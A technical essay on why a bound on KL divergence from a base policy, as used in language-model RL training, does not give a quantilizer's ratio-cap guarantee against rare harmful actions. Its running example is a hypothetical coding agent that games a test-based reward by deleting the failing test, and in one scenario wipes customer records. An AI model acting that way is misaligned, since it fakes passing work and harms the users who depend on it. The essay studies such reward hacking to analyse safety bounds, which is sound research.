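# Why a small KL divergence does not give a quantilizer's safety guarantee

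## Reference policies, imperfect rewards and distances between policies

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of language models use it during training to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, hoping that this will stop the model from learning to exploit mistakes in the score used to train it. Whether staying close makes the model safe depends on exactly what a small KL divergence limits.

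### Policies, rewards and errors

A policy is a rule for choosing actions at random. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every available action. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the practical condition that we can draw samples from the policy and find the probability of any particular sample.

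The base policy is the reference distribution over actions to which we compare another policy. For a language model, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning, trained only to predict text and imitate example answers. In more theoretical work, it may be the distribution of actions a competent human would take.

To improve on the base policy, a developer needs a score, but can compute only a proxy reward U. This differs from the true utility V, which is what the developer cares about, by an error X, so U = V + X. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this set-up in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They attribute the error in language-model training to causes including insufficient data and human biases. They also cite an agent that learned to get a high score in a racing video game without ever completing the course.

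The error X does damage because it doesn't average out when actions are selected for high U. An action can rank near the top by U because V is high or because X is high, so strong selection favors large errors as well as high value. Consider a coding agent that faces a failing test, with a proxy reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. The agent can try to repair the code, ask the user, or delete the test. Deleting the test earns the full reward but has negative value to the user, so X accounts for all of its score.

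How much of this happens depends on how hard the agent pursues U. Maximizing means taking the action with the highest expected score. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any action whose expected score clears a set threshold. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal to a limited degree, without searching for the most extreme way to score well.

A satisficing system, which accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, can still choose an extreme one. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagined a clever system ordered to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and that plan meets the threshold. They considered penalizing a system for optimizing too hard, as statisticians penalize overfitting, but noted that nobody knew how to measure optimization. KL divergence from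 a trusted base policy looks like a candidate because it is a single number that trainers can estimate, and it is zero when the policy matches the base policy.

### The average ratio and the largest ratio

Both measures that matter here are calculated from the density ratio, which is an action's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base policy. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 10 means the policy takes the action ten times as often as the base policy does. Suppose training shifts the coding agent as follows.

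| Action | Base policy | New policy | Density ratio | Log of ratio | New policy × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.118 | −0.094 |
| Ask the user | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| Delete the test | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

KL divergence is the average log density ratio over actions drawn from the policy:

KL(policy, base) = Σ policy(a) × ln [ policy(a) / base(a) ]

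The sum is over all actions a, and here it is the total of the last column, 0.147. Individual terms can be negative, as in the first row, but the sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. In the example it is ln 10, or about 2.303. Information theorists also call it the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and KL divergence belongs to the same family. A ratio cap is an upper bound on the density ratio across all actions, so max-divergence is the logarithm of the smallest ratio cap. For the new policy, the smallest ratio cap is 10.

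Both figures are in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms (base e ≈ 2.718). One nat corresponds to a ratio of e and equals about 1.44 bits, the unit that results from base-2 logarithms. The figures are easier to compare as ratios. For the same change to the same agent, the KL divergence of 0.147 nats corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.16 (the geometric mean over the policy's own actions), while the max-divergence corresponds to a ratio of 10.

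An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so KL divergence never exceeds max-divergence. A policy with a ratio cap of 10 therefore has a KL divergence of at most 2.303 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL(base, policy) averages over actions drawn from the base policy and inverts the ratio. For the coding agent it is 0.073 nats, half the earlier figure. The tenfold rise in deleted tests has little effect on it because the average weights that action by its probability under the base policy, which is only 0.01. The two directions can differ far more. An agent that always repairs the code has a KL(policy, base) of ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, but an infinite KL(base, policy), because the base policy sometimes takes actions that the agent never takes. If instead the policy takes an action that the base policy never takes, KL(policy, base) is infinite.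 KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions, though people loosely call it "KL distance".

Max-divergence has a direction too. The largest ratio of base to new policy in the table is 0.90/0.80, with a logarithm of just 0.118.

Reinforcement learning on language models uses KL(policy, base), called reverse KL. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models after the initial text-prediction stage, Lambert explains that the model generates its own training text in reinforcement learning, so it is natural to average over the policy's samples. The penalty then falls on probability that the policy places where the base policy would not. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason based on performance. Reverse KL lets a policy concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward answers, whereas forward KL tends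 to keep some probability on everything the base model might produce.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

The KL penalty became familiar through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then generates responses, receives scores from the reward model, and shifts its probabilities toward responses that score well. The reward model's score is the proxy reward U, and the training objective subtracts a penalty from it:

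expected U − β × KL(policy, base)

A policy that maximizes this objective is a KL-penalized policy. It multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces the objective to work in control theory from the mid-2000s, which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues adapted to fine-tuning language models in 2019.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the coefficient β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". β is measured in reward per nat. Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed value in open-instruct, an open training library, and with that value an extra nat of divergence has to add at least 0.05 of reward to be worthwhile. Suppose the coding agent's repairs succeed half the time and asking the user leaves the test failing. The base policy then has an expected reward of 0.46 and the new policy 0.50.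 The gain is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.05 × 0.147, or about 0.007, so the new policy scores higher on the objective even though it deletes ten times as many tests. The penalty would outweigh the gain only if β were above about 0.27.

Trainers can't compute the sum in the definition because it runs over every possible response. Instead, they sample responses from the policy, look up the probability of each token under both models, and add up the differences between the log probabilities. The average over many responses estimates the KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the policy receives the reward once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token.

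Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training, raising it when the measured divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. On the settings that Lambert quotes, each update changed β by at most 2%. One advantage was that runs with different random seeds ended at the same divergence, which made them comparable. Most later work went back to a small constant β.

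Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the consequences of reward-model errors, which is also the purpose most relevant to safety. The reward model is most reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that keeps producing such responses should encounter smaller errors. They cite supporting experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, who optimized an imperfect reward and found that performance on the true objective started to fall once the KL divergence grew too large. Shah and colleagues list two further uses, preventing drift away from coherent language and preventing the model from forgetting general abilities. Evidence that the penalty preserves fluent English, for example, is not evidence that it controls reward errors. The argument that it does control them concerns typical responses and leaves open what happens on the few atypical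 ones.

### Runs without a penalty

Since 2025 a growing number of developers have set β to zero, at least for training on reasoning, so the objective depends only on expected reward and no longer on the base policy. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer against the correct one, which leaves less error to exploit than a learned score does. Lambert links this advantage to dropping the penalty too, and it seems the best reason for doing so in mathematics. It is a weaker reason in tasks where the check is easy to fool, like the coding agent's tests.

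Another reason to remove the KL term is speed. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes removing it from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, including mathematics.

The penalty still has benefits. In *APO*'s (2025) experiments on models that handle images as well as text, the run without a penalty learned faster and did better on reasoning at most checkpoints, but the run with the penalty consistently did better on general benchmarks, which fits the worry about forgetting. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, describes a compromise in which the penalty is phased out. Without a penalty, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within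 40 steps and accuracy soon levelled off. With β at 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards, accuracy kept improving well beyond that point.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as disappearing from the training of agents that use tools over many turns. By Lambert's account, the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 contain no KL penalty and no reference policy. When Lambert's own group trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on no penalty. Attention has moved to the gap between the model being trained and the slightly older or numerically different copy that generates its training text. GLM-5's training, for example, discards tokens whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the training software and the text-generating software.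 Both probabilities belong to the current model, so this limit does not bound the distance from the base policy.

When β is zero, the KL divergence is no longer part of the objective, but trainers often still log it as a gauge. Lambert describes it as the "optimization distance spent" and notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. In a run with β at zero that Lambert shows, on the open model OLMo-2-7B, the divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. There is also evidence that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty, because it learns from the model's own samples.

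A small value is easily read as a sign of mild behaviour. For a small ratio cap, a theorem supports that reading. If no action is more than ten times likelier than under the base policy, the expected value of any non-negative harm is at most ten times its value under the base policy, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of the base policy ranked by proxy reward, has such a cap by construction. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on the idea, gives the tenfold figure for a quantilizer that samples from the top 10%. The coding agent's KL divergence of 0.147 nats may seem milder than a factor of ten, but does a small KL divergence give the same guarantee as a ratio cap?

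## The quantilizer's guarantee and the premises it needs

A policy limits every kind of harm if and only if it has a ratio cap, whatever its KL divergence. The quantilizer is the policy that gets the most proxy reward under a given cap.

### Sampling from the top of the base policy

A q-quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, highest first, and works down the list, adding up their probabilities under the base policy until the total reaches q. It then samples from the actions it has counted, in proportion to those probabilities.

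The line will often fall in the middle of an action, or of several actions that tie, so the exact definition needs a rule for splitting them. Let H be the total base probability of all actions that score strictly higher than action a, and let T be the total base probability of a and every action that ties with it. The quantilizer's probability for a is then

- base(a)/q, if H + T ≤ q (the action lies wholly above the line)
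- 0, if H ≥ q (it lies wholly below)
- (base(a)/q) × (q − H)/T, otherwise.

In the last case, the tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. This is Taylor's rule from 2015. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, breaks ties arbitrarily instead, which changes neither the expected proxy reward nor the guarantee. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the base policy. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

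For the coding agent with the failing test, deleting the test ranks first, with an expected proxy reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for repairing the code and 0 for asking the user. A 0.1-quantilizer raises the probability of deletion tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10. Repair has a base probability of 0.90, but deletion takes 0.01 of the top 0.10 and leaves only 0.09 for repair. The quantilizer therefore repairs the code with probability 0.90 and never asks the user.

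### From the ratio cap to the cost bound

In all three cases the quantilizer's probability for an action is at most the base probability divided by q. Now attach to each action an unknown cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the guarantee:

quantilizer(a) ≤ base(a)/q, for every action a

Σ quantilizer(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ base(a) × c(a)

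The left side of the second line is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the base policy's expected cost multiplied by 1/q. The proxy reward doesn't appear in that line, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, as MIRI notes. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance per decision of taking an action that does $10 million of damage, for an expected cost of $10 per decision. A 0.01-quantilizer takes that action at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its expected cost is at most $1,000 per decision. This bound applies to a single decision, and the factors can multiply when an agent quantilizes repeatedly.

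The guarantee only limits harm relative to the base policy. For the coding agent, every action in the top 1% of the base policy deletes the test, so a 0.01-quantilizer deletes the test every time. The density ratio is exactly 100 and the bound holds with equality, which is one reason to doubt that a small q always means mild behaviour.

### Why the guarantee requires a cap

Suppose a policy gives some action a* a probability greater than base(a*)/q. Taylor showed in 2015 that the bound then fails for some cost function. Let the cost of a* be 1/base(a*), and let every other action cost nothing. The base policy's expected cost is 1, so the bound allows an expected cost of at most 1/q. The other policy's expected cost is policy(a*)/base(a*), which is more than 1/q.

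A single action above the cap therefore breaks the guarantee. If the base policy never takes a*, its expected cost is zero however harmful a* is, and no multiple of zero limits the harm. So the guarantee that expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, for every non-negative cost, is equivalent to a ratio cap of 1/q. A limit on KL divergence can give that guarantee only if it also limits the largest ratio.

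The cost bound holds for any policy that satisfies the cap, not just a quantilizer. The retrained coding agent has a ratio cap of 10, so it has the same tenfold bound as the 0.1-quantilizer. But its expected proxy reward is 0.50, compared with 0.55 for the quantilizer, because it asks the user 10% of the time, while the quantilizer uses that 10% for repairs.

A cap of 1/q limits each action's probability to base(a)/q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The policy that gets the most proxy reward under this cap gives the highest-scoring action its full allowance, then the next-highest, and so on until no probability is left. This policy is the q-quantilizer. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that if max-divergence replaces KL divergence in the penalty familiar from language-model training, the policy that maximizes the resulting objective is also a quantilizer, with a q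 that depends on the penalty's coefficient, the rewards and the base policy.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* regards this optimality theorem as the important part of Taylor's work, because penalizing a policy for deviating from a safe one is already routine. The theorem fits a specific situation, where the developer trusts the base policy and knows only that the costs are non-negative. A developer who knows that deleting tests is harmful can do better by forbidding it than by quantilizing.

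The cap also requires the agent to choose randomly. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the base policy typically gives each exact action zero probability. Carey points out that an agent that settles on one action then has no guarantee, even if it chose that action by weighing reward against resemblance to human behaviour.

### An error that is small on average

In early 2016, Taylor gave a second justification for quantilizing, based on the proxy's error instead of a separate cost. The developer knows that the proxy reward U differs from the true utility V by at most ε on average over actions drawn from the base policy. The developer knows nothing else about the error, which could be enormous on actions the base policy rarely takes. The problem is to find the policy with the best worst case.

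Imagine an adversary who may place the error anywhere, so long as the average stays within ε. The most damaging choice is to spend the whole allowance on the action with the largest density ratio. Lowering V on that action by ε/base(a) uses up the allowance and lowers the policy's expected utility by ε × policy(a)/base(a). The policy can therefore count on a true utility of

expected U − ε × (largest density ratio).

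Among policies with the same largest ratio, a quantilizer has the highest expected U, so the best policy is a quantilizer for some q. In Taylor's version, the agent may also do nothing, and it should do so if even the best guarantee is below zero.

We can use the formula to choose q for the coding agent. Suppose deleting the test is worth −1 to the user and the proxy is accurate for the other two actions. The proxy's error is then 2 on 1% of the base policy's actions, so ε is 0.02.

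| q | Chance of deleting the test | Expected proxy reward | ε/q | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as q falls, but the guarantee soon gets worse. The guarantee is best at q = 0.91, where it is about 0.48. That quantilizer stops asking the user and otherwise hardly differs from the base policy.

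Without a cap, a small average error gives no protection. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a developer who tests a proxy on sampled states of the world and accepts the proxy if it rarely differs much from true value. The proxy and true value are both continuous functions that run from 0 to 1. They prove that, however strict the test, some proxy passes it but drives true value to its minimum under full optimization. Their construction adds a spike to the proxy at the worst state, so thin that sampling almost never finds it, but a strong enough optimizer ends up there.

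A quantilizer that uses the sampling distribution as its base policy would lose much less. If the proxy and true value differ by more than 0.001 with probability below 0.001, the average error is at most 0.002, and a 0.01-quantilizer's true value falls short of its proxy reward by at most 0.2. Cross and colleagues suggest using quantilizers. They also acknowledge that their spiked proxy is unnatural, and that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

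One of their smaller examples shows that a quantilizer can do worse than its base policy. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. The four possible settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The proxy is right about the first three but gives the crash a 1. A base policy that picks a setting uniformly at random has an average true value of 0.5. A 0.5-quantilizer chooses between the crash and the best setting with equal probability, so it averages 0.45. The formula gives the same figure, 0.95 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.45, where 0.95 is the expected proxy reward, 2 is the largest ratio and 0.25 is the average error. The guarantee is a lower bound on true value, and here that bound is below the base policy's average.

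The best policy also depends on how the developer measures "small on average". *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* works out the best policy for a whole family of measures. Quantilizing is best if the developer believes only that the average error is small and could be concentrated anywhere. If the root-mean-square error is small, which rules out the most extreme errors on rare actions, the best policy weights each action's base probability by how far its reward exceeds a threshold. This policy optimizes harder than a quantilizer, which treats all actions above its threshold alike. If the error is small on every action, the best policy takes the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

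The same post uses this reading to answer a worry about stability. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility never does better by randomizing than by taking its best action, so a capable agent would have a reason to remove its own randomness. An agent that guards against the worst case has no such reason, because all the error might be in any single action it picks.

### Hidden benefits

The cost bound came from multiplying an inequality by c(a), a step that fails if c(a) can be negative. A real proxy reward can miss benefits as well as harms, so c(a) may be negative for some actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a 2018 post by Vanessa Kosoy, explicitly assumes that the unknown cost is nonnegative and that its expected value under the base policy is at most 1.

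In Carey's set-up, true utility is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The base policy comes from human demonstrations, and its expected hidden reward is at least −k. This bound reflects the idea that teachers may leave things out of the reward function but should demonstrate those things properly. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how large the hidden reward can get in each direction.

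Suppose first that it never exceeds some number c. Then c minus the hidden reward is never negative, so it counts as a cost, and its expected value under the base policy is at most c + k. Applying the cost bound and shifting back gives

expected utility ≥ expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

If there are no hidden benefits, c is zero and this is Taylor's original bound. No other policy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer, but hidden benefits can greatly weaken that guarantee. With q = 0.01, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers it by 99 units. For example, the hidden reward could be +1 on 99% of the base policy's actions and −99 on the remaining 1%. It averages zero, so the demonstrations look fine. But if the harmful 1% also has the highest proxy reward, the quantilizer loses 99 every time.

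Now suppose that hidden losses are never worse than some number L, while hidden benefits have no limit. Plain optimization guarantees the highest available U minus L. Imitating the base policy guarantees the base policy's average U minus k. Carey's proof shows that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these. A quantilizer does badly here because, in the worst case, every action it takes has a hidden loss of L, offset by a huge benefit on an action it never takes. It then loses as much as the optimizer but collects less proxy reward. For example, let the highest U be 10, the quantilizer's average 9 and the base policy's average 4, with L = 5 and k = 1. The guarantees are 5 for the optimizer, 4 for the quantilizer and 3 for the imitator. If L is 1,000 instead, the first two guarantees fall to −990 and −991, and imitation is the only sensible choice.

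If hidden losses and benefits can be arbitrarily large, no policy except the base policy has a guarantee, and a 0.99-quantilizer is no safer in this respect than a maximizer. Any other policy must take some action more often than the base policy does and another action less often. If the first action has a large hidden loss and the second has a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel under the base policy, then scaling both up makes the other policy's loss as large as you like.

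This problem arises because Carey's assumption about the base policy concerns the *net* hidden reward, which lets benefits offset harms. Real actions can have large unforeseen effects of both kinds, but the original bound applies again if cost means only the harmful part of the hidden reward, with every benefit counted as zero, because cost then can't be negative. In the example with +1 and −99, the base policy's expected harm counted this way is 0.99 instead of zero. The bound is a hundred times that, or 99, which is exactly what the quantilizer loses. A developer can therefore always satisfy the premise that costs are non-negative, but only by making it harder to show that the base policy's expected cost is small.

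### How much harm the base policy already does

In 2015, Taylor defined cost in this one-sided way, as the amount by which an action turns out worse than doing nothing, or zero if it turns out better. Taylor also raised the worry that ordinary actions may have large effects in the distant future, as when a small delay changes who meets whom. Perhaps most actions are either very good or very bad in the long run, and a sufficiently intelligent system could predict which. The expected cost of ordinary behaviour would then be very high, and people would tolerate it only because equally large benefits cancel it. A quantilizer might keep most of the cost without the benefits. MIRI lists this among the cases in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

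Suppose that each ordinary action is equally likely to do 1,000 units of eventual good or 1,000 units of eventual harm. The base policy's expected cost is 500, so the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 50,000. This bound is true but useless, because no action can do more than 1,000 units of harm. If the proxy reward is unrelated to the distant effects, the quantilizer still does no net harm on average, because the top 1% of actions contains as many good ones as bad ones. The danger arises when a high proxy reward is correlated with harm, as it might be for a trading agent that makes its largest profits by destabilizing a market. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

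The argument for safety is more reassuring when the base policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants, as with an untrained neural network. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study such policies in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a policy must be competent to cause a catastrophe. A robot with an uninformed policy would fall over, and a coding agent that acts at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Unfortunately, a quantilizer needs a base policy whose best actions are worth taking, and the best 1% of random edits to grid software are still useless. Human decisions and the outputs of a trained language model are much better candidates, but the argument doesn't cover them because they are competent.

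A base policy's expected cost is also hard to estimate. In the discussion of *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, one commenter asks how anyone could know that an agent is acceptably safe without running it many times, and so sampling its most dangerous behaviour. Even if a base policy does no serious harm in 10,000 trial decisions, its chance of doing so could still be about 3 in 10,000 per decision, at 95% confidence. A 0.01-quantilizer could then do serious harm in about 3% of its decisions.

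A quantilizer's safety depends as much on where the base policy puts its probability as on the policy's average record. An AI system with the goal of reducing cancer rates might do so by causing more deaths from some other disease. MIRI uses this example to explain the appeal of quantilizing: if the base policy gives such a plan very little probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. The protection disappears if the base policy spreads its probability widely over possible plans. Another comment on the infrafunctions post argues that simple distributions over plans don't clearly distinguish the plans that create a new optimizer. Such plans could make up most of the top fraction, and the quantilizer would then usually hand its task to an optimizer with no cap.

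A narrower base policy avoids that problem but limits what the quantilizer can achieve, because the cap applies to successes too. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* imagines an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way people do, so its imitation of a human solver usually fails. If that imitation fills in the grid correctly once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer built on it succeeds at most once in 10,000. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* similarly warns that a quantilizer would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo.

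## What a small KL divergence allows on rare actions

A limit on KL divergence can't give the quantilizer's guarantee because it doesn't limit the largest density ratio. The divergence can stay small even when the ratio for a single action is very large, if the action is rare enough.

### One action in a billion

Suppose the coding agent's base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance, on each task, of wiping the company's customer records. After training, the agent does this once in a thousand tasks. To make room, it scales down the probability of everything else by about 0.1%, so its behaviour is otherwise the same as before. The KL divergence has two parts, one for wiping the records and one for everything else:

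0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000000001) = 0.001 × 13.816 = 0.0138

0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.999999999) = −0.0010

The total KL divergence is 0.0128 nats, less than a tenth of the 0.147 nats for the agent that deleted ten times as many tests. But the largest density ratio here is a million.

If wiping the records costs $1 billion and every other action is free, the base policy's expected cost is $1 per task and the new policy's is $1 million. A ratio cap of e^0.0128, or about 1.013, would have limited the rise to 1.3%, or about $1.01 per task.

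The KL divergence is small because it averages the log ratio over the policy's own actions, and the policy rarely takes this one. The ratio of a million enters that average as its logarithm, 13.8, with a weight of 0.001. Expected cost uses the ratio itself. Each action contributes its base probability times its density ratio times its cost, so a ratio of a million makes this action's contribution a million times larger than under the base distribution.

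Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence of a policy that takes one rare action a fraction *a* of the time and otherwise copies the base policy. It is about *a* × ln(*a*/*p*), where *p* is the action's probability under the base policy and is much smaller than *a*. Since *p* appears only inside the logarithm, making the action rarer under the base policy hardly increases the divergence.

| Base probability | Probability under the policy | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
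|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 0.0128 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10¹⁵ | 0.0335 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 0.00002 |

From the first row to the second, the density ratio grows a billionfold, while the KL divergence less than triples. In the last row, the ratio is a thousand times larger than in the first, but the KL divergence is about 650 times smaller.

Training could produce such a policy, because the exponential factor in a KL-penalized policy can easily be this large. With β at 0.05, an action that earns 0.69 more reward than every alternative becomes about a million times more likely relative to them. So if wiping the records earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.31, the policy in the example is the one that maximizes the usual training objective.

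A real training run might still miss this action. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions it has sampled, and ten million samples from the base policy would have only a 1% chance of including this one. In that case the protection comes from the weakness of the search, so a developer should expect to lose it as the search improves.

### The most that a KL divergence allows

A small KL divergence does put some limit on how probable the new policy can make a rare event. An event here is any set of actions, such as all the responses that reveal a certain password. Let *p* be its probability under the base policy and *P* its probability under the new one.

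First, sort all actions into two groups, those in the event and those outside it, and ignore any differences within each group. This can't increase the KL divergence, because discarding detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. In the survey by van Erven and Harremoës (2012), *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, this is the data processing inequality. It gives

KL ≥ P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln[(1 − P)/(1 − p)].

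Next, separate the logarithms. The right side equals

P ln(1/p) + (1 − P) ln[1/(1 − p)] − h(P),

where h(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it. The entropy is greatest for a fair coin, when it equals ln 2. That leaves KL ≥ P ln(1/p) − ln 2, which rearranges to

P ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves this bound in bits, with 1 in place of ln 2. The paper uses it to show that a learning algorithm that takes little information from its training data is unlikely to overfit.

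If an event has a one-in-a-billion probability p under the base policy, ln(1/p) is about 20.7. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy can give that event a probability of at most (10 + ln 2)/20.7, or about 0.52. Capping the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at e^10, or about 22,026, would allow at most 0.000022.

The figure of 0.52 comes from a bound that can't be tightened much in general, because Bassily and colleagues construct a pair of distributions for which it is nearly exact. An event has probability 1/n under the first distribution and 1/2 under the second, with n large. When n is a billion, the KL divergence of the second from the first is about 9.7 nats.

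Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, work out the exact limit, which is the value of *P* at which the first inequality above becomes an equality. It has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. A policy reaches the limit by scaling up the probabilities of all actions in the event by one factor and scaling down those of all other actions by another, as the coding agent did. No policy with a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats can wipe the records more than once in a thousand tasks. The simple formula gives a much looser limit of 34 in a thousand.

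These are the exact limits for an event with a base probability of one in a billion:

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability at that KL divergence | Highest probability under a ratio cap of e^KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0128 | 0.001 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 0.0068 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 0.059 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.000022 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Starting from a safer base policy helps little under a KL limit. If the event is a thousand times rarer under the base policy, a ratio cap makes the upper limit on its probability a thousand times lower, but with a KL divergence of 10 nats that limit only falls from 0.52 to 0.39. To keep an event's probability below one in a thousand at 10 nats, its base probability would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁶. With a ratio cap of e^10, a base probability of one in 22 million is enough.

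The choice between max-divergence and KL divergence matters in copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a trained model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular work, and requires the divergence between them to be at most k bits. Suppose the safe model would reproduce the work by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and k is 100. If k limits max-divergence, the trained model reproduces the work with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, whereas if k limits KL divergence, the event bound allows a probability of up to 101/1000, or about 10%.

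Vyas and colleagues give a guarantee based on KL divergence that also assumes the log ratio is rarely far from its average. Their bound adds a term δ, the probability that it is far from its average. For the coding agent, this happens when the agent wipes the records, so δ is 0.001 and the bound allows the whole increase.

The ratio cap doesn't fully prevent copying either, because it only limits the model relative to the safe one. Vyas and colleagues point out that if a prompt contains the protected text and asks the model to print it, the safe model will copy it too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy their max-divergence condition and still enable verbatim copying.

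### Harms with a known maximum

Pinsker's inequality gives a different limit, on how far the probability of any event can move:

|P − p| ≤ √(KL/2)

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) has a short proof that starts from the same two groups of actions. The policy's probability stays fixed at *P* while the base probability x moves from *P*, where the divergence is zero, to *p*. The divergence changes at the rate (x − P)/[x(1 − x)]. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the size of this rate is at least 4|x − P|, and integrating from *P* to *p* gives a divergence of at least 2(P − p)².

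This extends from events to costs. If a cost lies between 0 and a maximum R, its expected value is the probability that the cost exceeds t, added up over every threshold t from 0 to R. Each of those probabilities changes by at most √(KL/2), so

policy's expected cost ≤ base policy's expected cost + R × √(KL/2).

Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this holds when nobody knows which actions are harmful. It can be useful for common, moderate harms. If 5% of the base model's replies are rude and training moves the model by 0.0128 nats, at most 13% of the new model's replies are rude. (The exact limit is about 8.9%, and a ratio cap of e^0.0128 would give 5.1%.)

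The inequality is much less useful for rare disasters because it adds a fixed amount to the base policy's expected cost, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee multiplies that cost. With R at $1 billion and a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats, it allows an increase of $80 million per task. The actual increase in the example was $1 million, so the bound is correct but too loose to reassure a company. Making the base policy ten times safer lowers the quantilizer's bound tenfold but leaves the $80 million unchanged. Guaranteeing an increase below a millionth of R would require a KL divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. At 2 nats or more, the inequality is no help, because the allowed change is at least the full range. It also doesn't apply to a cost with no maximum, which needs a limit on some other divergence.

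Additive bounds like this are common in safe reinforcement learning. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent against simulated traffic meant to cause dangerous situations. It proves that the agent's expected total cost on real roads is at most the cost limit the agent meets in simulation, plus a term proportional to the largest single-step cost times the square root of a KL divergence. The divergence is between the simulated hostile traffic and a reference model of traffic.

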